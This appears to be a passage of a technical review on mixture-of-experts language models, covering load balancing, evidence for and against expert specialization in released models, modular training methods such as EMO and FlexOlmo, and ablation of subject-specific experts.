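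Hu and colleagues proposed two other losses. The first penalizes similarity between the internal activations of experts that run on the same token. They proved that when these activations are at right angles, the token's updates to the experts' output weights are too, so the experts learn different things from it. The second rewards the router for confidently pairing experts in neighbouring layers, so that tokens follow consistent paths through the model.

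Together these losses lowered perplexity by 0.09 to 0.26 across the same sizes and designs. The experts' activations overlapped less, and the router's choices were more decisive. In a medium-sized model without a shared expert, perplexity fell from 12.50 to 12.44 with the loss that separates experts, to 12.33 with the loss that links layers, and to 12.27 with both. Most of the improvement therefore came from more consistent routing rather than from directly making experts different. The two effects are related, however, because adding the loss that links layers also made the experts less similar.

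### Whether balance and specialization must conflict

Hu and colleagues proved that, when each token uses one expert, a perfectly balanced split into separate regions always exists. The proof chooses a direction in the space of token representations, sorts the tokens along it, and cuts the sorted list into equal blocks. With 12 tokens and four experts, the first three tokens go to the first expert, the next three to the second, and so on. The proof requires that the number of tokens be divisible by the number of experts, and that no two tokens on opposite sides of a cut have the same position along the direction.

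Each expert then has its own connected region and an equal share of the tokens. But the proof doesn't consider what the tokens mean, so a cut can divide one subject between experts. If 70% of the text is English and three other languages have 10% each, four equally used experts can't each handle one language. The proof also doesn't show that training would produce a balanced split, or that the split would help the model predict text.

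Candocia and colleagues studied a case in which the correct division of the data is known. Their data came from six well-separated groups, each with its own linear rule for predicting a number. They gave the model 16 linear experts because training usually needs spare experts to find every group. They counted a run as successful if the model's distribution closely matched the true one.

Without a balancing penalty, every run succeeded when the groups were equally common, and 85% succeeded when some were more common than others. The router used about as many experts as there were groups. With a strong penalty for uneven use, only 25% to 45% of runs succeeded, even when the groups were equally common.

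The penalty covered the router's average use of the experts over the data, so this failure did not come from balancing within small batches. One source of conflict is that 16 experts do not divide evenly among six groups. Perfectly even use would give each group two and two-thirds experts, so at least one expert would have to serve more than one group. Limited training may also have contributed, since Candocia and colleagues stopped each run after at most 10,000 updates.

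A mild penalty increased the effective number of experts from about six to seven in the equal case without reducing the success rate. The main advantage of leaving the router free appeared after training, when Candocia and colleagues could remove all but about six experts with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas strongly balanced models needed nearly all 16.

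## Observations of what experts in released models do

The developers of two early open models reached different conclusions about whether experts divide text by subject. Mixtral, released in December 2023, has eight experts per layer and runs two on each token. Its developers counted how many of each expert's tokens came from sources such as scientific papers and computer code. According to *RouterInterp*, they found little variation between sources and concluded that routing followed syntax more than topic. OLMoE, released in 2024, runs eight of 64 experts on each token. Its developers reported that text from different fields used markedly different experts.

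The two models may really differ. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, attribute Mixtral's lack of specialization to "sparse upcycling", in which every expert starts as a copy of the same layer from a dense model. But later studies also disagree about the same models, often because they measure different things.

### One neuron per concept

Herbst and colleagues compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of code and LaTeX. For each concept, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of that concept.

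*k*-sparse probing tests how concentrated a concept is by limiting a probe to *k* neurons. It first compares each neuron's average activation on tokens with the concept and on tokens without it. If a neuron averages 2.1 on verbs and 0.3 on other words, the difference is 1.8. The *k* neurons with the largest differences are kept, and a classifier is trained on those alone. The concept is concentrated in one neuron if that neuron works almost as well as 64, and spread out if the probe needs many neurons.

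Probes that used one neuron often had nearly perfect F1 scores on experts but did much worse on dense layers. F1 combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. The gap was smaller when probes used more neurons. Probes also scored higher on OLMoE than on OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that has about as many parameters in total and uses seven times as many per token, so total size doesn't explain the result.

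Scores were also higher in models with sparser routing. Mixtral, which runs a quarter of its experts on each token, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of 128 (about 6%). This matches the toy-model prediction that sparser routing reduces overlap between features. Herbst and colleagues conclude that sparse routing is the main reason experts' neurons are less polysemantic.

However, a one-neuron probe tests whether a concept is concentrated in one neuron, not whether that neuron responds only to that concept. A neuron that responds to both verbs and chemical names could still detect verbs well if chemical names were rare in the sample.

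### The advantage of choosing the best expert

The comparison also gives experts an advantage. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues probed every layer of the dense models and every expert in every layer of the mixture-of-experts models, then kept the best result. They had 32 candidates to choose from in OLMo-7B, 256 in Mixtral, 1,024 in OLMoE and 6,144 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The best of many noisy scores tends to be too high, and the error grows with the number of candidates.

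The experts' scores are also noisier, because each probe used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert. If Qwen3-30B-A3B spread 5,000 tokens evenly among its experts, each would receive about 312. A quarter of these, about 78, would be available for testing, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer.

Suppose every probe in every model had a true accuracy of 80% and made independent errors. By chance, the best of 36 dense layers would classify about 82% of its test tokens correctly, the best of Mixtral's experts about 86%, and the best of Qwen3-30B-A3B's about 95%. Selecting the best probe could therefore produce a trend like the reported one even if the neurons were equally good.

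Filtering the tokens can also change the balance between examples and non-examples. Herbst and colleagues balanced the tokens before filtering and don't mention rebalancing them afterwards. If 90% of the tokens that reached one expert were verbs, a probe that always predicted "verb" would have an F1 of about 0.95 without using any neuron.

Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter, but they report no control for this or for the number of candidates. A fair comparison would sort a dense model's tokens into groups and search the same number of candidates in both models. Results from inneratom-ai suggest that the grouping could matter, since neurons in two models looked almost as selective when a clustering algorithm grouped the tokens instead of the router. Experts may still have cleaner neurons than dense layers, but these scores can't show by how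 much.

### Experts with narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues also tried to describe whole experts. They gave a language model 20 passages in which an expert made its largest contributions to the residual stream, along with the tokens the expert made more likely. The model wrote one sentence about the expert's role. A second model used that sentence to judge 20 other passages, of which half were among the expert's strongest and half came from other experts in the layer. Most descriptions had an F1 above 0.8.

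Many of the roles are narrow. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another predicts terms from role-playing games, and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks, rather than specializing in broad subjects or simply processing particular words.

The LaTeX expert shows why counting an expert's inputs can be misleading. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into clusters and measured how far each expert differed from its layer's average, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 5,000 clusters, this expert scored 0.07 for the tokens it received and 0.35 for the tokens it promoted, so its output was specialized even though its inputs looked almost ordinary. An expert that handled fragments of Asian and African names had the opposite pattern, scoring 0.18 for its inputs and 0.13 for its output.

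Their broader argument against subject specialists is weaker. In late layers, experts' outputs looked much more specialized with 5,000 clusters than with ten. But apart from sampling error, splitting a cluster into smaller ones can only raise this kind of score or leave it unchanged, so an expert in biology could show the same increase. The ten large clusters also weren't subjects; one, for example, consisted of word stems.

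The researchers wrote new prompts for 30 OLMoE experts to test whether the descriptions captured what the experts cause. In one prompt, about "the elephant in the room", the expert was expected to run on the last "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases the expert was the largest contributor in its layer to the target word's score, or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so a place in the top eight shows little more than that the router chose the expert.

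The same experts did not run in 80% of cases on prompts written for other experts. An expert picked at random would not run 87.5% of the time, so this result is also unimpressive. The better evidence is that the router consistently chose the experts on prompts that matched their descriptions. But the test measured only an expert's direct effect on a word's score, and Herbst and colleagues did not ablate the experts to see what the model would lose.

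### Many topics in one expert

The inputs that activate an expert most strongly may not represent everything it does. *RouterInterp* studies what makes the router choose an expert, using sparse autoencoders to break down a token's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents it at a given layer, into features. For each expert, the researchers found the 20 features that most favoured its selection, then sorted descriptions of these features into about 50 topics.

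Each expert's 20 features covered an average of 10.8 topics in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model that runs four of 32 experts. They would cover one topic if each expert had a single subject, and 16.6 on average if they were drawn at random from 50 equally common topics. One expert responded to both C++ preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

Much as in superposition, one expert can process both recipes and C++ code with little interference because the two rarely appear together. Load balancing within small batches could also lead one expert to process unrelated subjects, because it forces the router to spread text on one subject over many experts.

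The comparison with chance is uncertain because some topics may have many more features than others. If so, a random set would cover fewer than 16.6 topics, and the experts may be less coherent than they seem. But an expert can also cover many topics while doing one job, such as predicting what follows "and" in recipes, contracts and code. *RouterInterp* does not establish whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the processing they need.

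The researchers also re-tested Herbst and colleagues' method of describing experts. They used 15 passages in which an expert ran, not just those where it contributed most strongly, and 85 in which it didn't. The average F1 was 0.31 for OLMoE and 0.38 for gpt-oss-20b. These scores aren't directly comparable with the original ones, because always answering "yes" gives 0.67 on a balanced test and only 0.26 on this one. But for 19% of OLMoE's experts, the description didn't identify any of the passages in which the expert ran. Descriptions based on 45 features per expert scored 0.60 for OLMoE and 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b, so a longer list of topics captured more of what the experts received.

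*RouterInterp* also repeats Mixtral's test on gpt-oss-20b, using about 10 million tokens from 16 sources. Some experts strongly favoured a source such as scientific papers or code, but most received text from each source roughly in proportion to its share of the data, as in Mixtral. This fits the idea that each expert handles many small topics, whose differences would largely average out over a broad source.

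### The same experts in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a few experts dominate regardless of subject. They studied OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which they grouped into nine fields. They averaged each expert's router weight within each field. From the experts that ranked near the top in more than 80% of the fields, they selected those with the best combinations of high and stable rank. They called these experts a "Standing Committee".

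The committees had between one and five members per layer. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 routed experts received 70.5% of the routing weight. This model also has two shared experts meant to hold common knowledge, but some of its routed experts still became generalists.

In the paper's full results, the committees took the majority of the weight in only 15 of 90 layers, although according to the abstract they do so consistently. Ten of those layers are in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, five are in Qwen3-30B-A3B and none are in OLMoE, where the highest share was 44%.

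However, pairs of fields in OLMoE shared, on average, between seven and eight of their eight most heavily weighted experts. This may be partly because Wang, Xu and colleagues generally recorded routing only at the last token of each question. Multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words or punctuation whatever the subject, and similar final tokens would go to similar experts.

They also tested DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary web text in ten languages. Small committees appeared again, with 12% to 66% of the weight, so the pattern does not depend entirely on multiple-choice questions. But the members often changed. In six of the 14 layers with results for both kinds of text, the two committees had no expert in common. The model may tend to concentrate its routing on a few experts without always using the same ones.

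In another test, Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in one layer at a time. In the layers they highlight, accuracy fell from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the share of unanswered questions rose from 3% to more than a third. Guessing among the four options would give 25% accuracy, so the model had partly lost the ability to give a valid answer. This shows that the suppressed experts were important, but not that they were more important than other experts, because the researchers did not suppress random experts for comparison, a limitation they acknowledge.

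Words such as "the", "which" and "suppose" repeatedly went to the same members of the committees of experts, while technical terms were spread over many experts. This suggests that the committees handle grammar and common phrasing. A model can therefore have generalists alongside more selective experts.

### Routing as a map of hidden states

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain these patterns by how the router works. It multiplies a token's hidden state *h* by a matrix *P*, which has one row per expert, to produce the experts' scores. For any two tokens,

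‖*Ph*₁ − *Ph*₂‖ ≤ ‖*P*‖ ‖*h*₁ − *h*₂‖

where ‖*P*‖ is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Tokens with similar hidden states must therefore have similar scores. The researchers proved a tighter version of this bound, using only the directions in which hidden states vary most, and checked its predictions in five models.

On this account, experts seem to specialize in subjects because text on different subjects produces different hidden states. If all hidden states also share a component, that component pushes every token towards the same experts, which could explain the committees.

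Similar hidden states are sufficient for similar routing but not necessary, although the abstract describes them as both. A difference between hidden states does not affect the router's output if it is at right angles to every row of the router's weight matrix, so tokens with very different hidden states can go to the same experts. The measurements include such cases.

Hidden states also reflect more than subject matter. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick ran 60 different models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems through three mixture-of-experts models. Two models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, which was no more than one model's solutions to two different problems shared. The way a solution was written therefore affected routing about as much as the problem it solved.

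Routing can also change when a model goes from reading a prompt to writing an answer. The late layers of gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Once the model began to answer the question, the experts it used overlapped less with those for the Wimbledon passage. Studies that record routing only on prompts, as the MMLU study did, can miss specialization that appears during an answer.

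*Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* (Ye, Yuan and Sharkey, 2026) used the same property of the router to divide each hidden state into a part that affects routing and a part that doesn't. In six models, information about a token's language, identity and position was mainly in the part that doesn't affect routing, especially in middle layers. This may help explain why experts often match such categories poorly.

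In nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b, single experts handled unrelated tokens, but tokens with the same top-ranked expert in each of the nine layers usually had related meanings, even across languages. For example, the English word "overseas" shared its sequence of experts with two Chinese words that have the same meaning.

Some of this precision is inevitable, because tokens that share a sequence have gone to the same expert at all nine steps, and 32 experts per layer allow about 35 trillion sequences. A sequence also can't be removed on its own, since its experts belong to many other sequences. It is more useful as a description of a token than as evidence that any expert specializes.

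### Specialized neurons inside mixed experts

If experts handle several subjects, the neurons inside them might still specialize. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured each neuron's contribution on chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. The measure depended on the neuron's activation, the weight the router gave its expert, and the size of the vector the neuron added to the output.

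In each layer of six models, the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores were selected for each kind of text. Two samples of the same kind had 58–74% of these neurons in common, compared with 15–24% for samples of different kinds. Random sets of the same size would share about 6%.

The router could produce some of this difference by sending similar text to the same experts. Zhou and colleagues therefore calculated the overlap to expect if each expert contributed the same number of neurons, but chosen at random. The measured overlap was between 22 and 40 percentage points higher on average, so the important neurons within each expert also tended to be the same across samples.

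For a given kind of text, 13–23% of the experts contained 66–83% of the neurons that ranked highly for that kind alone. The router also tended to send that kind of text to those experts. They contained neurons for other kinds too, so an expert that is used more for mathematics can still process much other text.

These neurons did not all specialize in subject matter. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended writing about similar content, the top neurons overlapped by only 35%, versus more than 60% between samples in the same format. A neuron could rank highly for medicine partly because of the format of the medical text. The score also does not show whether a neuron represents one concept or several within its field.

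### Where the studies really disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once it is clear whether each finding is about neurons, single experts or groups of experts. An expert that receives many kinds of text can contain separate neurons for each kind, so *RouterInterp* and Zhou and colleagues can both be right. Herbst and colleagues' findings about neurons could also be true even if no single sentence describes an expert. Similarly, a group of generalist experts could handle common words in every subject while other experts handle technical terms.

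The MMLU study is harder to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' routing results, because both examined OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the MMLU study, Wang, Xu and colleagues found that nearly the same experts served every field. Zhou and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B, the share of tokens routed to the experts associated with one kind of text was 26 percentage points higher in that text than in other text. The most likely explanation is that Zhou and colleagues counted routing throughout each text and compared very different kinds, such as Chinese and code, while the MMLU study mostly used the last token of English exam questions. Recording the routing of every token in the same exam questions would test this.

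The disagreement between Herbst and colleagues and *RouterInterp* is more substantial, because both make claims about whole experts in OLMoE. Differences in scoring explain some of the disagreement, but they don't settle whether an expert's apparently unrelated inputs need the same processing. To find out, researchers would have to ablate an expert on each kind of input and check whether the model loses the same ability every time.

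Models also seem to differ in how much their routing depends on the current token. In a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, *RouterInterp* predicted routing with an F1 of 0.30 from the current token alone and 0.73 from the learned features. In OLMoE, the scores were 0.56 and 0.74. A conclusion about one model's experts may therefore not apply to another's.

These observations cannot show that sparse routing caused the specialization, because no two of the released models differ only in how sparsely they route. Mixtral's experts have 14,336 neurons each and Qwen3-30B-A3B's have 768, and the two models also differ in developer and training. Isolating the effect of sparsity would require training models on the same data, with the same number and size of experts, while varying only how many experts run on each token.

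## Training experiments that make modules usable on their own

A mixture-of-experts model could send every biology question to the same few experts and still need its other experts to answer well. Most studies of released models measured which experts the router selects, which doesn't show whether those experts are sufficient, meaning that they can do the job without the others. To test that, researchers have to switch off the other experts and see what the model can still do.

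Modules that work on their own could reduce the memory needed to run mixture-of-experts models. These models save computation by using only a few experts for each token, but different tokens need different experts, so a computer usually has to load all of them. If the experts for one subject worked without the others, someone who needed only that subject could load just those experts.

### Modules that compete for images

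Rossigneux and Haroun tried to produce modules that are sufficient on their own in image networks, using a method called Sparse Competitive Modules. In their main experiment, they divided a hidden layer of 512 neurons into four modules. For each image, the network computes each module's energy, which is the magnitude of its activation vector. It keeps the activations of the module with the most energy and sets the others to zero, a step called top-1 masking. There is no separate router, and only the winning module learns from the classification error on that image.

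With masking alone, one module could win every image, much as a router can collapse onto a few experts. The method therefore converts the four energies into probabilities and adds a term to the loss based on entropy, which is high when probabilities are spread evenly and zero when one option has all the probability:

routing loss = average entropy for single images − entropy of the average probabilities

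Suppose there are two modules and two images. If both modules have a probability of one half for each image, both entropies are 0.69 and the loss is 0. If both images go to the first module with certainty, both entropies are 0 and the loss is also 0. If each image goes to a different module with certainty, the first entropy is 0 and the second is 0.69, so the loss is −0.69. Training therefore favours confident assignments that differ between images.

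The modules divided the images partly by class, even though these terms don't use the class labels and a network could satisfy them by sorting images by brightness. On ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, the mutual information between an image's class and its module was 0.649, out of a maximum of 1.39 for four modules, compared with 0.036 in an ordinary network. Classes from the same broad group, such as animals of one kind, shared a module about three times as often as they would by chance. Accuracy was 57.84%, compared with 58.77% for the ordinary network.

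The ordinary network was bound to score low because its "modules" were arbitrary blocks of neurons. A network trained with the cross-cluster penalty is a fairer comparison because its training also depended on the module boundaries, but it scored only 0.049.

To test whether the masking mattered, Rossigneux and Haroun trained a control network with the same routing loss but left all its modules active. Its modules' energies still varied with the image's class, so they looked specialized. But when the researchers kept only the winning module at test time, the network performed poorly. During training, the modules always worked together, so none of them had to be sufficient on its own.

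Conversely, modules that work alone don't necessarily work well together. In one run, a network trained with masking classified 58.06% of images correctly with one module active and 53.54% with all four. When two layers had modules, the figures were 59.42% and 36.24%.

The ablation results are weaker evidence of specialization. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the module that won its images most often, then ablated one module at a time. In the second of the three hidden layers (fc2), ablation reduced accuracy by 22.38 points on the module's own classes and 11.39 on the others. That gap of 10.99 points was close to the 10.58 found in the same test on the ordinary network. In the third layer, the gap was 18.15 points, compared with about 7 in the ordinary network. These figures come from a single run of each network.

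Ablating a module hurt the other classes even though each image used only one module. This happened because a class's images didn't all go to the same module, and because neighbouring modules could share neurons in the version tested.

Adding modules to the first hidden layer, fc1, reduced performance by an unclear amount. The text gives a drop of 3.04 points, but the table shows a fall from 58.80% to 57.16%, which is 1.64 points. In the later layers, masking barely reduced performance in the same set of runs, and the modules carried more information about the class. The networks of Shi, Ouyang and Qian also specialized more in later layers.

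Even the sufficient modules were each only part of one layer, and they all depended on the same image filters and final classifier.

### A shared pool of experts for each document

In a language model, a module has to handle a whole text rather than a single image. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained a mixture-of-experts model of the same name, in which all the tokens in a document must use experts from the same limited pool. They reasoned that tokens in the same document are usually about the same subject, so document boundaries could replace subject labels.

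The router first computes its usual probabilities, where *p*ₜ(*i*) is the probability of expert *i* for token *t*. For a document of *T* tokens, the pool consists of the *d* experts with the highest average

(1/*T*) Σₜ *p*ₜ(*i*)

The router sets the probabilities of experts outside the pool to zero and divides the rest by their sum so that they add up to 1. Each token then uses the *k* experts with the highest probabilities.

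Suppose there are four experts, two tokens and a pool of two, and each token uses one expert:

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Second token | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.275 | 0.30 | 0.075 |

The pool is A and C. The second token would have gone to B, but B is not in the pool, so it goes to C, whose probability rises from 0.40 to 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If *d* equals *k*, every token in the document uses the same experts. If *d* equals the total number of experts, the model is an ordinary mixture of experts.

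In shorter training runs with the pool size *d* fixed at 32, the model scored 36.6% on MMLU with 32 experts but only 33.6% with all 128. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a random pool size for each document, between eight and the total number of experts. A model trained this way scored 37.0% with 32 experts and 38.1% with all of them.

Load balancing over only a few documents also conflicted with the pool and made training unstable, so Wang and colleagues balanced over many documents at once.

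The main model has 14 billion parameters, with about 1 billion active per token. It has 128 experts per layer, one of which is shared, and runs eight per token. Wang and colleagues trained it on 1 trillion tokens, then on 50 billion more while lowering the learning rate. They also trained a standard model with the same design on the same data. Both models have the same routing sparsity, so the difference between them comes from how many experts are available across a whole document.

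### What the full model loses

Wang and colleagues conclude that EMO matches the standard model when all the experts are available. These are the scores, in percent:

| Test | Standard, 1 trillion tokens | EMO, 1 trillion tokens | Standard, 130 billion tokens | EMO, 130 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 59.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 | 51.0 | 49.2 |
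| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 | 37.5 | 38.1 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version | 19.3 | 18.5 | 15.8 | 15.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 13.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 |

EMO scored slightly higher than the standard model on MMLU and 0.3 to 1.9 points lower on the other benchmarks. Any one of these differences could be noise, but the pattern is the same after both lengths of training, so the pool probably lowers performance slightly. On GSM8K, EMO scored 12.0% and the standard model 13.9%, which means EMO gave about one-seventh fewer correct answers.

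### Keeping only the experts for one subject

Wang and colleagues then tested whether small groups of experts were enough to answer questions in a single subject. They divided the MMLU questions into subjects such as physics, law and history, and ran the model on 40% of the questions in each. For each subject, they ranked the experts in each layer by average router probability on these questions and deleted all but the highest-ranked. They tested the smaller model on the subject's remaining questions without further training.

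With 25% of the experts, EMO lost about 1 percentage point on average, while the standard model lost about 10. With 12.5%, EMO lost about 3 points and the standard model about 15. On MMLU, a 15-point loss would leave the standard model at about 27%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The table shows EMO's scores with different numbers of experts. The last column is for a standard model that used document pools only during the final 50 billion tokens of its training.

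| Experts kept per layer | EMO, MMLU | EMO, MMLU-Pro | EMO, GSM8K | Pools added late, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 | 41.3 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 | 32.1 |

The losses are somewhat larger as a share of the model's score above chance. The full model scores 17.8 points above chance on MMLU, and with 16 experts it loses 2.9 of those points, or about a sixth.

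The late change made the standard model much more modular, though less so than using pools from the start. This is a little surprising, since Qiu and colleagues found that switching to global load balancing late in training helped much less than using it throughout. A direct constraint on each document may change how experts specialize more easily than global load balancing does.

EMO needs particular experts for each subject. When Wang and colleagues kept random experts instead, performance quickly fell to the level of guessing as they kept fewer. Training with small pools therefore did not simply teach the model to cope with missing experts, since any 16 experts would then have worked. A single prompt containing a few worked questions was enough to choose a good group.

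The groups did less well on MMLU's "other" category, which collects questions that fit none of the subjects. In the shorter training runs, EMO's groups of 32 and eight experts scored lower on this category than models of the same size trained from scratch, though they matched or beat such models on the named subjects. Wang and colleagues see this as further evidence that abilities are localized, because a mixed set of questions should need many groups. They left the category out of their averages, so the averages apply only to users with a clearly defined subject.

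### Subjects instead of word types

Wang and colleagues examined how each model divided text among its experts. They took the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents, grouped them by router probabilities into 32 clusters per model, and had an AI system describe the clusters.

The standard model's clusters mostly corresponded to types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so the tokens of one document were spread over many clusters. EMO's clusters corresponded to subjects such as health, US politics, and reviews of films and books. Most tokens in a document belonged to the same cluster, except the first token, which had its own cluster. At the first token, the model has no earlier text from which to identify the subject.

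Part of this result follows from the training rule, which makes the tokens of a document share experts. But the rule doesn't require two documents about health to use the same pool. A more direct test compared patterns of expert use across 24 subject categories labelled by people. In the standard model, most pairs of subjects had similarities above 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical. In EMO, the similarities were mostly below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related subjects were more similar than unrelated ones.

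This helps explain why the standard model fails with only a few of its experts. If one expert handles prepositions and another handles names, a text on any subject needs both. Such experts may be highly specialized, but no small group of them is enough for a subject.

### Other ways to build separable experts

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, had the same aim as EMO and also avoided subject labels. Their loss has the same two entropy terms as Sparse Competitive Modules but applies them to tokens and experts, rewarding confident routing of each token and even use of the experts overall. When they fine-tuned the model for one task, they reversed the second term to concentrate the work in fewer experts, then deleted the least used ones.

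Shen and colleagues compared their model only with dense ones. When Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the method, it performed no better than a standard mixture of experts, and its performance fell significantly once fewer than 40% of the experts remained. A likely reason is that the entropy terms apply to each token separately, so a router can satisfy them by always sending "the" to one expert and "of" to another. In the image experiments, the same terms applied to a whole photograph, so one module had to handle everything in it. EMO's pool similarly applies to a whole document.

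In *MONET*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) instead used 262,144 experts in every layer. Storing that many separate experts would take too much memory, so they built each one from two interchangeable parts, with 512 choices for each part and therefore 512 × 512 combinations. Some experts specialized in narrow topics, such as chemical compounds or US states. One responded to "Bay" in place names and another to the "Bay" in "Bayesian".

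Park and colleagues tested the effect of removing experts, not whether a group of them could work alone. They assigned an expert to a subject if its router probability was at least twice as high on that subject as on any other, and then deleted all of that subject's experts. Across 14 subjects, this lowered accuracy on the subject by 0.4 to 5.5 points, and accuracy on most other subjects changed by less. The drops are small partly because the model's overall MMLU score was only about 10 points above chance.

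The results were clearer for a version trained on computer code. Deleting the experts for Python reduced the share of Python problems the model could solve within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, but reduced the share in five other languages by only 1.1 points on average. Deleting the experts for JavaScript reduced the share by 9.1 points in JavaScript and by an average of 1.4 points in the other languages. OLMoE, which has far fewer experts, had none that were specialized by the same criterion.

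Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, assigned the subjects by hand. They started with a model trained on public web text and made seven new experts, each trained separately on one dataset, such as news, mathematics or computer code. The original model ran alongside each new expert during training but stayed frozen, so every expert learned to work with the same model. The researchers could then combine the experts without training them together. They designed the method for organizations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data.

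The combined model averaged 52.4 over a range of tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The comparison also includes a "math expert" and a "code expert", which did well on their own subjects and poorly on most others. But these seem to be complete dense models, each trained further on one dataset, not modules taken out of the combined model. Their scores therefore don't show whether a FlexOlmo module would work on its own, and training a module with a frozen partner doesn't push it to do so.

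Wang and colleagues also point out that subject labels can be ambiguous or hard to obtain, and that assigning subjects in advance makes it harder to use the model for new ones. EMO's groups can instead be chosen after training, to suit whatever questions the user has.

### Whether removing the experts removes the subject

EMO's results show that a small group of experts can be enough to answer biology questions, but not that the model would fail at biology without that group. If two groups of experts have both learned biology, the model could lose either one and still answer the questions. Training with small pools might even encourage such duplication, since every pool has to supply all the skills its document needs.

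Zhou and colleagues tested whether ordinary mixture-of-experts models need particular neurons to handle particular types of text. Removing the 10% of neurons that ranked highest for a type of text greatly reduced performance on matching tasks, while removing the same number of generally unimportant neurons reduced it only slightly. However, some of the top-ranked neurons were also important for other types of text, so some of the drop could have come from general damage.

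Shi and colleagues tested a whole module in FlexOlmo by removing its news expert. The model became worse at writing news, and its performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. Since no other expert had trained on the news dataset, this also removed everything the model had learned from that data. The public model, which the researchers trained without news articles, still scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the complete combined model, so removing the expert did not remove the ability to write news.

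A model that never trained on a subject is therefore a better benchmark for removal than a score of zero. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues used this benchmark in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added small modules to a dense language model, one for each of several labelled subjects. Text on a subject always updated that subject's module but only sometimes updated the core network, which runs on every input.

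In one experiment, the subjects were types of children's story. Roland and colleagues measured the network's performance by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which that model had the same loss. With only the module for stories about alien encounters switched on, the network performed on those stories like an ordinary model 99% of the way through training. On stories about deadlines, whose module was off, it performed like an ordinary model 61% of the way through. A separate model that had never trained on deadline stories matched the 65% point. Switching off the module therefore removed about as much ability as leaving out the data would have, and the remaining ability came from what all the stories have in common. The method gave similar results for virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics in a model with 800 million parameters.

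In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to make a subject removable from models that had already learned it. They added new experts to existing mixture-of-experts models and trained them on text about hazardous biology or cybersecurity. The new experts began as copies of the experts that this text activated more than general text did. During further training, hazardous text could update only the new experts, and the models processed general text without them.

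In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts reduced accuracy on a test of hazardous biological knowledge by 48.4 percentage points and changed the MMLU score by less than 3 points. This is strong evidence that the model's hazardous knowledge depended on those experts, although some of it remained in the original experts and in the parameters shared by all text. Jin and colleagues used a mild unlearning method to reduce what was left, and the combination resisted later fine-tuning better than unlearning alone.

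In both of these studies, people labelled the text to be separated, and the training rules were designed to keep it out of the rest of the network. EMO has no such rule, so text about biology can update any expert that enters its pool, as well as the shared expert and the attention layers. Wang and colleagues suggest, as future work, that developers could exclude groups of experts for unwanted subjects. A direct test would be to delete the experts EMO uses most for biology, then compare the loss in performance on biology with the loss on other subjects and with the effect of deleting the same number of random experts.

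## Ablation studies of dropout, redundancy and self-repair

A network can retain an ability after a specialized unit is ablated because other units duplicate that unit's function or because later layers partly compensate for its removal. One suspected cause of the duplication is dropout, which ablates neurons at random during training.

### Why dropout could spread functions out or separate them

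Dropout sets a random fraction of a layer's activations to zero at each training step, so the network has to learn to give good answers whichever neurons are missing. After training, all the neurons are active.

If the dropout rate is 0.1 and a single neuron carries some function, the network loses that function on 10% of training examples. If two neurons each carry a complete copy, the network loses the function on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of examples, and with three copies, on 0.1%. In general, a dropout rate of *p* removes all *k* independent copies with probability *p*ᵏ. The second copy protects the function on 9% of examples and the third on only another 0.9%, while each copy takes up a neuron that could do something else. Dropout should therefore encourage a few copies rather than many.

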